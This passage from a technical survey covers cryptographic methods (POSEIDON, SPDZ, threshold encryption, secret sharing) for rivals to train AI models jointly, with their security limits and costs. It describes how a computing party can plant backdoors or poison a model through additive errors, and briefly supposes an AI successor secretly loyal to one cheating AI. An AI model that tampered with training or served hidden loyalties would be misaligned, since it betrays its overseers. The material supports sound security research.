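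Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks this way in *POSEIDON*, using the CKKS encryption scheme. A CKKS ciphertext has two parts, c₀ and c₁, and c₀ + c₁s equals the message plus a small error. The secret key s is the sum of the parties' key shares. To decrypt, each party multiplies c₁ by its own share, adds noise and publishes the result. Adding these results to c₀ gives approximately the message without anyone assembling s.

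A training step in POSEIDON has four stages:

1. One party, P1, sends the encrypted weights to all the others.
2. Each party runs the forward and backward passes on its own data, which never leaves its machines. The gradients come out encrypted because the weights are.
3. The parties add up their encrypted gradients and pass the total to P1.
4. P1 updates the encrypted weights.

POSEIDON replaces the activation functions with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up one of a ciphertext's "levels", and a ciphertext without levels no longer decrypts correctly. Ciphertexts start with six levels, but one forward and backward pass through a single layer uses about nine if the polynomials have degree 3. The parties therefore have to keep refreshing ciphertexts. Each party adds a large random mask to the ciphertext, then they jointly decrypt it, encrypt the masked value again, and remove the masks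 while the value is encrypted. With ten parties this takes about 0.09 seconds, but all ten must take part.

| Dataset | Parties | Layers with weights | Training time | Accuracy | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 1.4 hours | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 6 | 185 hours | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 8 | 1,404 hours | 41.1% | 43.6% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Sav and colleagues extrapolated the training times for both and obtained the accuracies by simulation.

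The POSEIDON paper also compares its system with secret sharing on a somewhat larger MNIST network. With three parties, training took 73.1 hours with POSEIDON and 0.56 hours with FALCON, which relies on two of its three servers being honest. The settings differ in other ways, but the factor of 130 gives a rough idea of how much slower training was in 2021 without relying on an honest majority.

POSEIDON keeps the model secret even if all parties but one collude, provided that everyone follows the protocol. It does not stop P1 from changing the model. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a number, so P1 could add an encrypted number of its choice to any weight, even though it cannot read that weight. The others would have trouble noticing. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) criticizes POSEIDON for making anomalies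 hard to detect, since nobody can examine the encrypted model during training. Sav and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could protect against cheating, though they would require more computation. These proofs show that a party computed correctly without revealing its data.

### Encrypted training since POSEIDON

*HADES* (2026) calls POSEIDON impractical because training takes hours to days, and credits a later system, HERCULES, with reducing the complexity. The latest gains have come from arranging the encrypted numbers better. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) packed numbers from several examples into each ciphertext, which cut the number of refreshes by a factor of 2.5. It fine-tuned a two-layer language model on a batch of 16 examples in 650 seconds, eight times as fast as the best earlier system. However, one client in FELID holds the entire secret key, so it can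 decrypt without colluding with anyone.

The speedup should carry over to a split key, because computing on ciphertexts works the same way when the key is split, as Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) point out in *HE-OFT*. They consider training under encryption impractical for the models they study, although Sav led the earlier work on POSEIDON. In HE-OFT, each client fine-tunes a public model on its own unencrypted data and encrypts only the changes to the last layer. A server merges these changes without decrypting them. The merged model reached 61 to 79 percent accuracy on five tasks, compared with 20 to 48 percent for a client training alone.

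HE-OFT also has a weakness that the threshold does not reflect. When a client queries the model, the server computes an encrypted answer and the other clients help decrypt it. A dishonest server could instead send them a piece of the encrypted model. Kanpak and colleagues prove that the clients cannot tell the difference from the ciphertext unless they can break the encryption. With four classes, the whole last layer fits into one ciphertext, so a single such request could expose it. The clients could protect themselves by recomputing every answer under encryption and checking that the ciphertexts match, or by demanding a proof from the server. HE-OFT includes neither safeguard and assumes the server is honest.

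Decrypted messages can also leak the secret key. The small error in a decrypted CKKS message depends on the key, so someone who sees enough decryptions can recover it unless the key holders add enough noise to hide the error. HE-OFT's implementation adds far less noise than its security proof requires, and at its current settings the required amount would make the answer unusable.

### Reading, altering and halting with five parties

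The table gives the smallest coalition that can do each kind of damage when five parties own the model. The sizes are for a protocol that checks for cheating and, if enough parties remain, can continue without those who leave. Without these features, a single party can alter the model or halt the run under every scheme in the table. Altering the model here means tampering with the computation and excludes supplying bad data, which any party can do.

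| Scheme | Read the model | Alter it undetected | Halt the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 5-of-5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Replicated or Shamir, 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Replicated, 2-of-3, run by three of the five | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold encryption, 5-of-5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Threshold encryption, 3-of-5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With Shamir's scheme and a threshold of three, all five shares of a weight lie on one parabola. If two parties falsify their shares, the three honest shares still determine the parabola, and the false ones will not fit it. If three parties cheat, they can choose any new value for the weight, draw the parabola through that value and the two honest shares, and give themselves shares that fit.

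With threshold encryption, all the parties can see the same ciphertexts, so a single honest party can detect tampering if every step comes with a proof that it was done correctly. This holds even if the coalition that tampered is large enough to decrypt the model.

Raising the threshold, the number of shares needed to reconstruct the model, makes the model harder to steal but easier to block. With five parties and a threshold of k, any k parties can read the model by pooling their shares, and any 6 − k can block it by withholding theirs. Any two parties can therefore steal the model if the threshold is two, and any one party can block it if the threshold is five. With a threshold of three, stealing or blocking the model takes a majority.

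Continuing without a party can also weaken secrecy. If one of five parties leaves, the other four can reshare the weights among themselves. But four parties can multiply Shamir shares directly only if two shares are enough to reconstruct a secret, so any two of them could then read the model.

A party may also read the model and then block the others. Suppose all five have agreed to open the finished model under additive sharing. Whoever sends its shares last already has everyone else's, and can keep the model to itself by sending nothing. According to Gordon's doctoral thesis (2010), protocols can guarantee that either everyone or no one gets the output if a majority is honest, but not in general if half or more are dishonest. Lindell (2021) writes in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that two parties cannot even toss a coin fairly. The parties can avoid the risk of opening the model by leaving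 it in shares, but then they need one another for every prediction.

An honest majority also does not guarantee that rivals can keep their data from each other. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky note in *MPC with Friends and Foes* that the classical definitions do not count it as a privacy violation when one honest party learns another's inputs. A protocol could therefore respond to cheating by sending all the data to a party known to be honest and still satisfy the definition. Companies or states using such a protocol would be giving their data to a competitor, since "honest" means only that the party followed the protocol.

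### Two rivals and a third party

With only two parties, an honest majority means that both are honest, so *The Many Flavors of Multiparty Computation*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, classes two-party computation as dishonest majority. Using more machines does not help, because if A and B run five machines between them, one of the two controls at least three.

The rivals could use 2-of-2 sharing or encryption and accept that either can halt the run. They could instead add a third computing party, C, and use 2-of-3 sharing, which is much faster. In Sav and colleagues' comparison, SecureML took 81.7 hours with two parties and FALCON took 0.56 hours with three for the same job, though FALCON is also several years newer.

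Adding C means the rivals must again trust another party. C is less dangerous than a sole operator because it cannot read the model alone, but it can do so together with either rival. A must trust C not to collude with B, and B must trust C not to collude with A. For an American and Chinese project, C might be a third country, and both governments would have a strong motive to win it over.

VeilTune relies on a less visible third party, a trusted dealer that supplies the Beaver triples. The dealer knows the random number a that masks each secret x. If it tells one of the two computing parties a, that party can work out x from x − a, which both parties see. Zhou, Tofigh and colleagues report in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Machine Learning* that the engineering body IEEE has a separate category, "server-aided", for systems that leave such work to an outside server. The two parties can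 make the triples themselves with oblivious transfer, but this takes more computation and communication.

### Whether the parties are really separate

Cryptography cannot show that the parties are independent. Tan and colleagues assume that their three servers do not collude. If two of them secretly exchanged shares, they could still follow the protocol and send the same messages as before, so the third would have nothing to detect. Escudero suggests thinking of corrupt parties as different identities of a single entity, which may be literally true if one company or government secretly controls several participants.

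The parties can make gradual theft harder by refreshing their shares. In the Shamir example, they could add a random line through the origin, such as 12z, to the line 7 + 30z. The secret stays 7, but the shares change from 37, 67 and 97 to 49, 91 and 32. A thief who took party 1's old share and later took party 2's new one would calculate 2 × 37 − 91 = −17, or 84 modulo 101, instead of 7. Lindell describes this threat as an adversary that breaks into different machines over time and loses control of some when their owners clean them up. Refreshing works only if the parties delete their old shares, because two parties that secretly kept theirs from the same period could still combine them years later to recover the secret.

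Parties that never collude may still depend on the same supplier. If all three servers rent machines from one cloud company, that company may be able to read all the shares in their memory. CRYPTGPU runs on Nvidia's computing platform, so all of its servers depend on one chip designer, and compromised chips or drivers could expose every share. Using different clouds and chips would reduce this risk but would not prevent the parties from colluding.

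Every party in POSEIDON's experiments used the same open-source encryption library, Lattigo. If a library used by every party had a flawed random number generator, an outsider who knew about the flaw might be able to predict all their key shares, and would then not need any of them to collude.

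## Parties that follow the rules and parties that cheat

SecureML, POSEIDON and VeilTune keep the data and weights secret only if every party runs the agreed program. Their security proofs assume this, so they do not cover a party that adds a number of its own in the middle of a training step. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what a cheating party could achieve and how likely the others are to notice.

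### Three kinds of adversary

In security definitions, a single adversary controls all the corrupt parties and pools everything they see. The definitions differ in what the adversary may make those parties do.

An honest-but-curious adversary has its parties follow the protocol, but keeps every input, random number and message they handle. A protocol is secure against it if a simulator could fake this record from the corrupt parties' inputs and outputs alone. This definition covers only secrecy. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of MPC protocols, that correctness holds in this model by assumption. The corrupt parties may also choose their inputs freely. For example, Xie and colleagues count a data owner as honest-but-curious even if it adds public sentences to its training batches to probe the secret adapter.

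A malicious adversary can make the parties it controls send any message or stop sending messages at any time. In the ideal world, it can only choose those parties' inputs and, in most versions, stop the computation. A protocol with malicious security limits the adversary to the same powers in the real world.

Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed an intermediate model in 2007. A covert adversary can deviate as freely as a malicious one, but it does not want to be caught. A protocol is secure against covert adversaries with deterrence factor ε if the honest parties have at least an ε probability of catching any attempt that would break security. If ε is ½, a cheater may succeed half the time, and the protocol relies on the risk of being caught to deter it.

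### The argument for the weaker model

Honest-but-curious protocols need less computation and communication, and much of the research on training under MPC uses them. Jagielski and colleagues describe the usual defense of this choice, which is that cheating serious enough to matter would show up when the parties test the model's accuracy, and that an established company would not risk its reputation by cheating.

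Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) built *Helen*, a system for training linear models, partly for two large North American banks that wanted to detect money laundering across both customer bases. The banks said they were not comfortable relying on their competitors' good behavior, so Helen protects each participant even if all the others are malicious.

Concern for reputation deters cheating only if a party expects to deal with the others again. In Wei Dai's construction, both AIs shut down once the joint successor has their resources. Neither would then have a reputation to lose, and a successor secretly loyal to the cheater would keep serving it. Reputation is a stronger deterrent for companies and states, but it still requires a real chance that cheating will be detected.

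In an earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*, Jagielski, Escudero, Rachuri and Scholl suggested that an honest-but-curious protocol might suffice if the parties checked the finished model's accuracy with a malicious-secure protocol. They then planted a backdoor in a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Changing one pixel made the altered model classify a zero as a one. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 99.9 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the honest model, so it would have passed the proposed check.

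### Planting a backdoor without seeing the model

The earlier multiplication of 7 by 6 with a Beaver triple shows the weakness this attack uses. A ended with 62 and B with 80, which add up to 142, or 42 modulo 100. If A adds 5 to its share, the product becomes 47. A does not need to know either factor, and B receives no suspicious message. Nearly all honest-but-curious protocols allow such additive errors, and some allow no other kind of tampering.

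The attacker has to choose the errors without seeing the weights, the training examples or the gradient. Random errors would ruin the model, which the other parties would notice. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could choose errors that plant a backdoor without otherwise breaking the model.

The experiments used a simulator that trains on readable numbers, uses the approximations common in MPC, and lets the attacker add errors only where a real protocol would. The models were logistic regression (the yes-or-no model described earlier, extended to more than two answers) and neural networks with two layers. They were trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on two standard sets of records called Texas and Purchase. For both Texas and Purchase, the training set had 20,000 records and the attacker had another 20,000.

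The backdoor was meant to make the model classify examples of one class as another whenever the first number in the input was 1. For Fashion-MNIST, this could mean classifying a T-shirt as trousers when one pixel has full brightness. Against logistic regression, the backdoor worked on at least 99.96 percent of triggered test examples, averaged over ten runs. A variant intended to make the model misclassify five particular examples always succeeded. Neither attack reduced average accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points. Backdoors in the two-layer networks were also highly successful and reduced accuracy by at most 4 points.

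On Purchase, the network's accuracy fell from 55 to 51 percent. A four-point loss can be noticeable, but the parties have no copy of the model trained without cheating to compare against, and they could easily blame a result of 51 percent on difficult data or a poor choice of settings.

Additive errors can do other kinds of damage:

- **Weakening the model for one party.** Five simulated parties each contributed census records from a different US state. An attack on California's contribution lowered a network's accuracy by 7.2 points for California and by 2.7 points on average for the others.
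- **Strengthening poisoned data.** A few mislabeled examples in the Texas data achieved their aim 8 percent of the time. When a dishonest computing party amplified their effect, they succeeded every time, and accuracy stayed at 60 percent.
- **Exposing training data.** An attacker who sees the finished model can try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it recognized 3 percent of the Texas records used in honest training of logistic regression and 76 percent after tampering. A cruder attack recovered training images almost exactly, but it reduced the model to guessing.

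Jagielski and colleagues did not test large transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They expect their results to carry over to larger models, but there is reason to doubt this. Two networks trained separately can behave alike yet have very different weights, so errors worked out on the attacker's own network usually don't suit another one. They therefore needed a separate method for the two-layer networks, which relies on those networks' simple structure. Fine-tuning may be more exposed because it starts from public weights, and Jagielski and colleagues mention it as an exception to the rule that gradients do not transfer.

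### Partial protection

Jagielski and colleagues also consider defenses weaker than full malicious security, such as using a malicious-secure protocol only for the softmax at the end of the forward pass. Softmax takes less than 1 percent of the computing time in Keller and Sun's system, so this would add little overhead. It would stop the privacy attacks, the poisoning attacks and the attacks on one party's contribution, which all work by tampering with the softmax. Backdoors would still be possible, because an attacker can plant them through the multiplications in the backward pass.

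Another idea is to check a random fraction of the multiplications. If an attacker falsifies p of them and the parties check a fraction α, the attacker escapes with probability (1 − α)ᵖ. The attack on Fashion-MNIST falsified about 1.5 million multiplications. If the parties checked one in 50,000, the attacker would have about a one in ten trillion chance of escaping. However, Jagielski and colleagues did not try to keep the number of errors low, and they think an attack with orders of magnitude fewer could still work. With 1,500 errors and the same checking rate, the attacker would escape 97 percent of the time. They also do not know how to build such a protocol, because the attacker must not learn in advance which multiplications the others will check.

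### Authentication tags

The standard remedy for cheating is to check everything. SPDZ, a protocol that Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published in 2012, does this with authentication tags. It protects an honest party even if all the others are malicious. The parties hold shares of a random secret key α that none of them knows. Every shared value x has a tag, a second shared value equal to α times x.

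SPDZ works modulo a prime, here 101. If α is 23 and x is 7, the tag is 23 × 7 = 161, which is 60 modulo 101.

| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key α | 23 | 60 | 64 |
| x | 7 | 58 | 50 |
| Tag αx | 60 | 17 | 43 |

To open x, the parties exchange their shares and add them. They then check the result:

1. Each party multiplies its share of the key by the opened value and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. A gets 17 − 7 × 60 = −403, or 1 modulo 101, and B gets 43 − 7 × 64 = −405, or 100.
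2. Each party commits to its number by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of it. They reveal the numbers only after exchanging fingerprints.
3. They add the two numbers. The sum is 101, or 0, so they accept the opened value.

Suppose A adds 5 to its share of x and sends 63 instead of 58. Both parties then believe that x is 12. In the check, A computes 4 and B computes 83, which add up to 87 instead of 0. To pass, A would have to report 18, which means adding 5α to its 4. Here 5α is 115, or 14 modulo 101, but A does not know α. Every value of α is equally likely to A, so whatever number it reports has a 1 in 101 chance of passing. Without the commitments, A could wait to see B's 83 and then report 18.

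Real systems use much larger primes. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which applies SPDZ to digital signatures, gives the chance of a forgery as 1/p per check for a prime p, and at most ℓ/p over ℓ checks. This chance is negligible with a 64-bit prime, but with the signature scheme's own prime, about 8.4 million, it is up to 1 in 5,500 over the 1,536 checks.

The tag of x + y is the sum of the tags of x and y, so each party adds its tag shares without sending a message. To multiply x and y, the parties use a Beaver triple whose a, b and c already have tags. They open x − a and y − b, whose tags they can check, and then each party computes its shares of the product and the product's tag locally. Weights, gradients and the optimizer state can keep their tags from one training step to the next. If a party falsifies its share of a product, the error shows up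 when the parties open a value computed from it.

A valid tag does not prove that a triple is correct. If c is 5 too large when the parties create its tag, every check will pass and the product of 7 and 6 will be 47. The parties therefore sacrifice some of their triples, either by opening a random selection to confirm that c = ab or by using up one triple to test another. Poisoned training examples also get valid tags, which only prevent a party from changing the examples later.

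The simple version of the tag fails modulo 2⁶⁴, the arithmetic that VeilTune and many other systems use because it suits ordinary processors. The same problem appears in the toy arithmetic modulo 100. If A adds 50 to a value, the correct tag changes by 50α, which is 0 when α is even and 50 when α is odd, so A can forge a tag half the time. De Viti and colleagues explain that lengthening every value and the key by s bits reduces this chance to about 2⁻ˢ.

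### What happens after a failed check

When a check fails, the honest parties stop. SPDZ provides security with abort, meaning a cheater cannot make the others accept a false result but can prevent them from getting any result. Some stronger guarantees need an honest majority.

| Guarantee | What a cheater can still do | Possible without an honest majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Stop the run, possibly after seeing the output, without the others learning who did it | Yes |
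| Identifiable abort | Stop the run, possibly after seeing the output, but the others learn the identity of at least one cheater | Yes |
| Fairness | Stop the run, but only if it forgoes the output too | Not in general |
| Guaranteed output delivery | Neither stop the run nor keep the output from the others | Not in general |

*Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness* (2024) uses an auction to show the weakness of plain abort. A dishonest bidder can learn the highest bid and then end the run, so the others learn neither the result nor who cheated. The paper makes SPDZ fair when fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, with negligible overhead in most applications.

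Two parties do not need a protocol that identifies the cheater (identifiable abort), because an honest party that detects cheating knows the other party did it, though it may not be able to prove this to an outsider. With more parties, identifiable abort restores some of the deterrent that the reputation argument relies on, but with additive shares the remaining parties would still have to start again.

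Guaranteed output is impossible for two parties. If B could always finish the run after A disappeared, a dishonest B could pretend that A had disappeared, finish the run alone, and repeat this with different inputs of its own to learn about A's data. When a majority of the parties are honest, the dishonest minority is too small to do this.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) avoids the limit by adding a third party that everyone trusts to follow the protocol. The computation can then be completed with up to n − 2 of n parties corrupt. However, two rivals who could agree on such a party would have less need for malicious security.

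During a training run of weeks or months, the parties can save their shares at intervals and resume from the last checked step after an abort, but only if the party that stopped the run is willing to return. They would also need a new key and new tags for all the weights, because *Security Fixes*, from the developers of the MPC framework MP-SPDZ, advises against reusing a key after a failed check.

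### The price of malicious security

Tags double the number of values the parties store and process, and also require longer numbers and tested triples. In *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack*, Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by training two small neural networks on MNIST with three parties, using both a SPDZ-based protocol and their own version of SecureNN, which is honest-but-curious. The SPDZ-based protocol took about 2.1 times as long on a local network and up to 2.7 times as long over a simulated long-distance connection.

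The true ratio for Liu and colleagues' system is higher, because they did not count the time spent preparing the triples. Their SPDZ-based protocol also sent roughly 40 to 75 times as much data as SecureNN, partly because it used numbers of more than 145 bits instead of 64. In return, it protects against active cheating and tolerates two corrupt parties out of three, while SecureNN tolerates one.

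More recent measurements are for other neural network tasks, which rely on the same multiplications and comparisons. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a program that checks whether small changes to an input could change a network's answer, and tests it under two MP-SPDZ protocols designed for a dishonest majority. Switching from the honest-but-curious protocol to the malicious-secure one increased the running time from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and the data sent from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes.

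In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 for running trained networks on special hardware. The figure comes from a performance model and covers inference, which has no backward pass or optimizer.

A reasonable first estimate is thus that training takes two to four times as long with a malicious-secure protocol as with its honest-but-curious counterpart, not counting the generation of triples. This may be too low for large models, because the gap between the two kinds of protocol widened as the matrices grew in De Viti and colleagues' benchmarks of 25 protocols.

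The choice of protocol and algorithm can affect running time more than the choice of adversary. The robustness check took 4.3 seconds with a specialized honest-but-curious protocol, about 40 times faster than with the general one. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a standard training algorithm under SPDZ would take three months to fit a linear regression for four parties, while Helen, also malicious-secure, took less than three hours with a different algorithm. De Viti and colleagues found that on a slow network, a malicious-secure protocol with an honest majority could compare numbers faster than honest-but-curious garbled circuits because it sent much less data.

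### The dealer behind the triples

Many of the fastest systems leave the preparation of random numbers to a trusted dealer, as do VeilTune and the robustness check. A dealer that colludes with one computing party can expose the other's secrets, as the previous section explained. It can also tamper with the model without colluding. If it hands out shares of c + 5 instead of c, the product of 7 and 6 becomes 47. Like Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, the dealer can add errors to multiplications it cannot see.

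Security against malicious computing parties does not remove this risk. In some systems with this security, the dealer supplies the tags along with the triples, so a false triple arrives with valid tags. The parties would have to test the triples themselves, which they have no reason to do if they trust the dealer. If the dealer also knows the key α and gives it to one of the parties, that party can forge any tag.

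Xue and colleagues study function secret sharing, which makes comparisons fast but needs large one-time keys. For a single pass of BERT-Base, a 2018 language model, the dealer has to send 17.1 gigabytes to honest-but-curious parties. In Xue and colleagues' model of a malicious-secure system, this rises to 37.6 gigabytes, and delivery takes 37.6 of the pass's 43.9 seconds.

Xue and colleagues propose putting the dealer into a small protected module next to each party's graphics processor. The two modules generate matching random numbers locally, which reduces the delivery to less than a megabyte, and they also check the processors' work. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this only moves the trust to the modules, which see the secret inputs. Their security proof also excludes physical attacks, although each party in a joint training run would have physical access to its own module.

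In SPDZ and its successors, the parties usually make the tagged triples together instead of relying on the dealer. Liu and colleagues' ratios do not include the work this takes.

### Flaws in protocols and software

A security proof applies to a protocol as written, but programmers may implement something slightly different. In *Rushing at SPDZ*, Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) examined three implementations of SPDZ. Two of them could leak information about the key α when several parts of a computation ran at the same time. An attacker could use the leak to falsify the output and, in some cases, learn private inputs. Kyster and colleagues also found other problems in all three, and concluded that no open-source MPC software is ready for production use.

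The problem in MP-SPDZ, according to its developers, arose when one thread used a result from another before the parties had checked it. This allowed selective failure attacks, in which a cheater tampers with a value so that the check fails only if some secret has a particular value. The cheater then learns something about the secret from whether the run stops. Training a large network would involve many threads, so a fix that made each thread wait for the others' checks could slow training down.

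Some published protocols are themselves flawed. In *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) broke Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, three protocols that were supposed to be secure against malicious parties. Each uses four parties, one of which may be corrupt. Two parties can compute every message, so one sends it and the other sends a fingerprint for comparison. To save time, the parties postpone the comparisons until just before they reveal the output.

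The delay lets a cheater send one honest party a false value. That party unknowingly uses it in its next calculation and sends back a wrong result. During the final check, another honest party sends the fingerprint of the correct result. By comparing the two, the cheater can test guesses about a secret value or even work it out. The check exposes the cheating, but too late to protect the secret.

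The original proofs did not reveal this because they covered a slower version with immediate checks. Brüggemann and Schneider also found a gap in the proof of SWIFT, a three-party protocol for machine learning. They propose a combined check that adds little overhead and reveals only whether anything went wrong. The maintainers of the three affected software packages, including MP-SPDZ, had fixed the flaws or added warnings by the time the attack became public in March 2026.

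Simple programming errors can be just as serious. MP-SPDZ's list of fixes includes one for a missing initialization that set every share of the key α to zero in computations on bits. When α is zero, every correct tag is also zero, so any forged value passes the check. Another bug made every 64th random bit zero, and the developers noticed it only when it caused problems with initializing machine learning models.

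## What secure training costs beside a frontier training run

Training on secret shares is slower than ordinary training because the parties' chips do more arithmetic, the parties send each other a great deal of data, and they spend time waiting for each other's messages. More chips reduce the time spent on arithmetic, and faster connections reduce the time spent sending data. Spending more money reduces the waiting time much less, because that time depends on how far apart the parties are and how many exchanges must happen one after another.

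Part of the extra arithmetic comes from the length of the shares. Graphics processors have fast routines for multiplying matrices of floating-point numbers, but a 64-bit floating-point number cannot hold the product of two 64-bit shares exactly. In CRYPTGPU, Tan and colleagues split each share into four 16-bit blocks, multiply the blocks separately and combine the results. Six of the sixteen pairs of blocks contribute only multiples of 2⁶⁴, which drop out, so each matrix multiplication becomes ten.

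Most of the traffic comes from the nonlinear functions. VeilTune's figures work out to nearly a kilobyte per party for every number that passes through a GELU. In ordinary training, the same number takes up two or four bytes and usually stays on one machine.

### The cost of a small fine-tuning run

Xie and colleagues ran VeilTune on two servers, each with one Nvidia A100 GPU. They simulated a local network at 3 gigabits per second with a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, and a long-distance connection at 200 megabits per second with a round trip of 40 milliseconds. The runs had 150 steps, except for RTE, which had 100. The amounts of data are per party.

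| Task | Local, per step | Data per step | Local, full run | Long-distance, full run | Data, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 59.6 s | 25.9 GB | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB |
| AG News | 146 s | 71.5 GB | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| RTE | 234 s | 114.2 GB | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Yelp | 283 s | 136.9 GB | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | 20.5 TB |

The SST-2 run takes 150 steps, each on 32 film reviews averaging 17 tokens, for a total of about 82,000 tokens. The parties exchange 3.9 terabytes to process them. The trusted dealer's random numbers add another 6.8 GB per step, which the times in the table do not include.

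Xie and colleagues do not separate computing, sending and waiting, but their figures allow a rough split for SST-2. Sending 25.9 GB at 3 gigabits per second would take 69 seconds, which is longer than the whole step. The figure therefore presumably counts both what a party sends and what it receives, and the two can travel at the same time. A step takes 1,208 rounds of messages, not counting the optimizer's. If each round costs one full round trip, the time divides up as follows:

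| | Local network | Long-distance connection |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring data | 35 s | 518 s |
| Waiting for messages | 1 s | 48 s |
| Computing and everything else | 24 s | 98 s |

The last row should be about the same in both columns, but it is probably larger for the long-distance connection because real transfers fall short of the nominal speed. In both cases, the parties spend most of their time moving data.

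GELU alone accounts for 59 percent of the data. The backward pass accounts for only 11 percent, so leaving it out saves little. Xie and colleagues tried replacing it with a method that estimates the gradient from the losses of two forward passes with slightly different weights. This method took 929 steps to come close to its final accuracy, compared with 58 for Adam, and would have required about 24 times as much data as Adam.

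*SecP-Tuning* reports 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB for fine-tuning all 355 million weights of RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with the weights also kept secret, 26 times VeilTune's time and 17 times its data. Keeping the weights secret explains only part of the gap. This full fine-tuning runs all 24 blocks on shares, compared with VeilTune's eight, and uses CrypTen's standard functions, which need more communication. The two papers' experiments also ran on different machines.

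Some of the other figures in *SecP-Tuning* are inconsistent. The paper reports that one step of full fine-tuning on 512-token texts transfers 970 GB in 652 seconds over a 3-gigabit-per-second connection. Such a connection can carry only about 245 GB in each direction in 652 seconds, and the times listed for the parts of the step add up to 792 seconds. The totals for the SST-2 run are at least physically possible.

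### Training from scratch

The best-documented large example of training from random weights, rather than fine-tuning, is still from 2021. Tan and colleagues timed single training steps of AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, using three servers with one graphics processor each. From these timings, they estimated that 100 passes through the photographs would take about 10 days with CRYPTGPU and 375 days with FALCON, which ran on ordinary processors. At the speed they measured for ordinary training, the same run would take about 13 minutes.

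CRYPTGPU was faster than FALCON even though it sent 6.98 GB of data per step, compared with FALCON's 2.35 GB. Arithmetic was the bottleneck in FALCON, where matrix operations took 86 to 99 percent of the computing time, and graphics processors made these operations 25 to 72 times faster. Faster processors would now help much less. In VeilTune, which also runs on graphics processors, even infinitely fast chips would save less than half of the time.

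Training from scratch under homomorphic encryption is still limited to tasks about the size of handwritten digit recognition. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) moved the encrypted arithmetic for a small MNIST network to a graphics processor, which cut the time for 100 updates from four hours to five minutes. Ten passes through 4,800 images took 49 minutes. The encrypted network reached 90.35 percent accuracy, compared with 90.41 percent from ordinary training.

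### The size of frontier runs

Researchers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, xAI's public statements are often vague. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites newer *New York Times* calculations of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the Grok 4 figure and some fifty million times that of the first GPT model in 2018.

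A leading model can take less than this. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

### What the same hardware could train on shares

The estimates from here on are rough calculations from Xie and colleagues' measurements and are not published results. They assume honest-but-curious parties and a dealer that supplies the triples. Security against malicious parties would probably make everything take two to four times as long.

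Ordinary training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token. For 355 million weights and 82,000 tokens, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An A100 running at a third of its top speed does about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and would finish in less than two seconds. VeilTune took 8,940 seconds (about 2.5 hours), so training on shares took about 5,000 times as long.

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction. A processor working on such small batches would run well below a third of its top speed, and if ordinary training took ten seconds, the slowdown would be only 900. But VeilTune ran only a third of the blocks on shares and computed gradients only for the adapter, so counting just the arithmetic the parties did on shares raises the slowdown to more than 25,000. Tan and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 2,000 for image classifiers, although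 the networks they timed give ratios between about 600 and 1,600.

Suppose that each of two parties has enough hardware for an ordinary run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a slowdown of 5,000, they could together carry out a run of about 10²³ FLOP on secret shares, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 5,000 equals a little over five years of growth.

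Parties that cared enough about trust might accept a five-year handicap. But the calculation assumes that every pair of processors still has its own 3-gigabit connection as the number of chips grows. It also wrongly assumes that a larger model needs the same amount of data per operation.

### What a large model would have to send

When n tokens pass through a layer of width d, the parties multiply an n × d matrix by a d × d matrix. This takes n × d² multiplications, but with a matrix triple each party sends at most n × d + d² numbers. The number of inputs to GELU and similar functions also grows only in proportion to n × d. So doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles most of the data sent per token.

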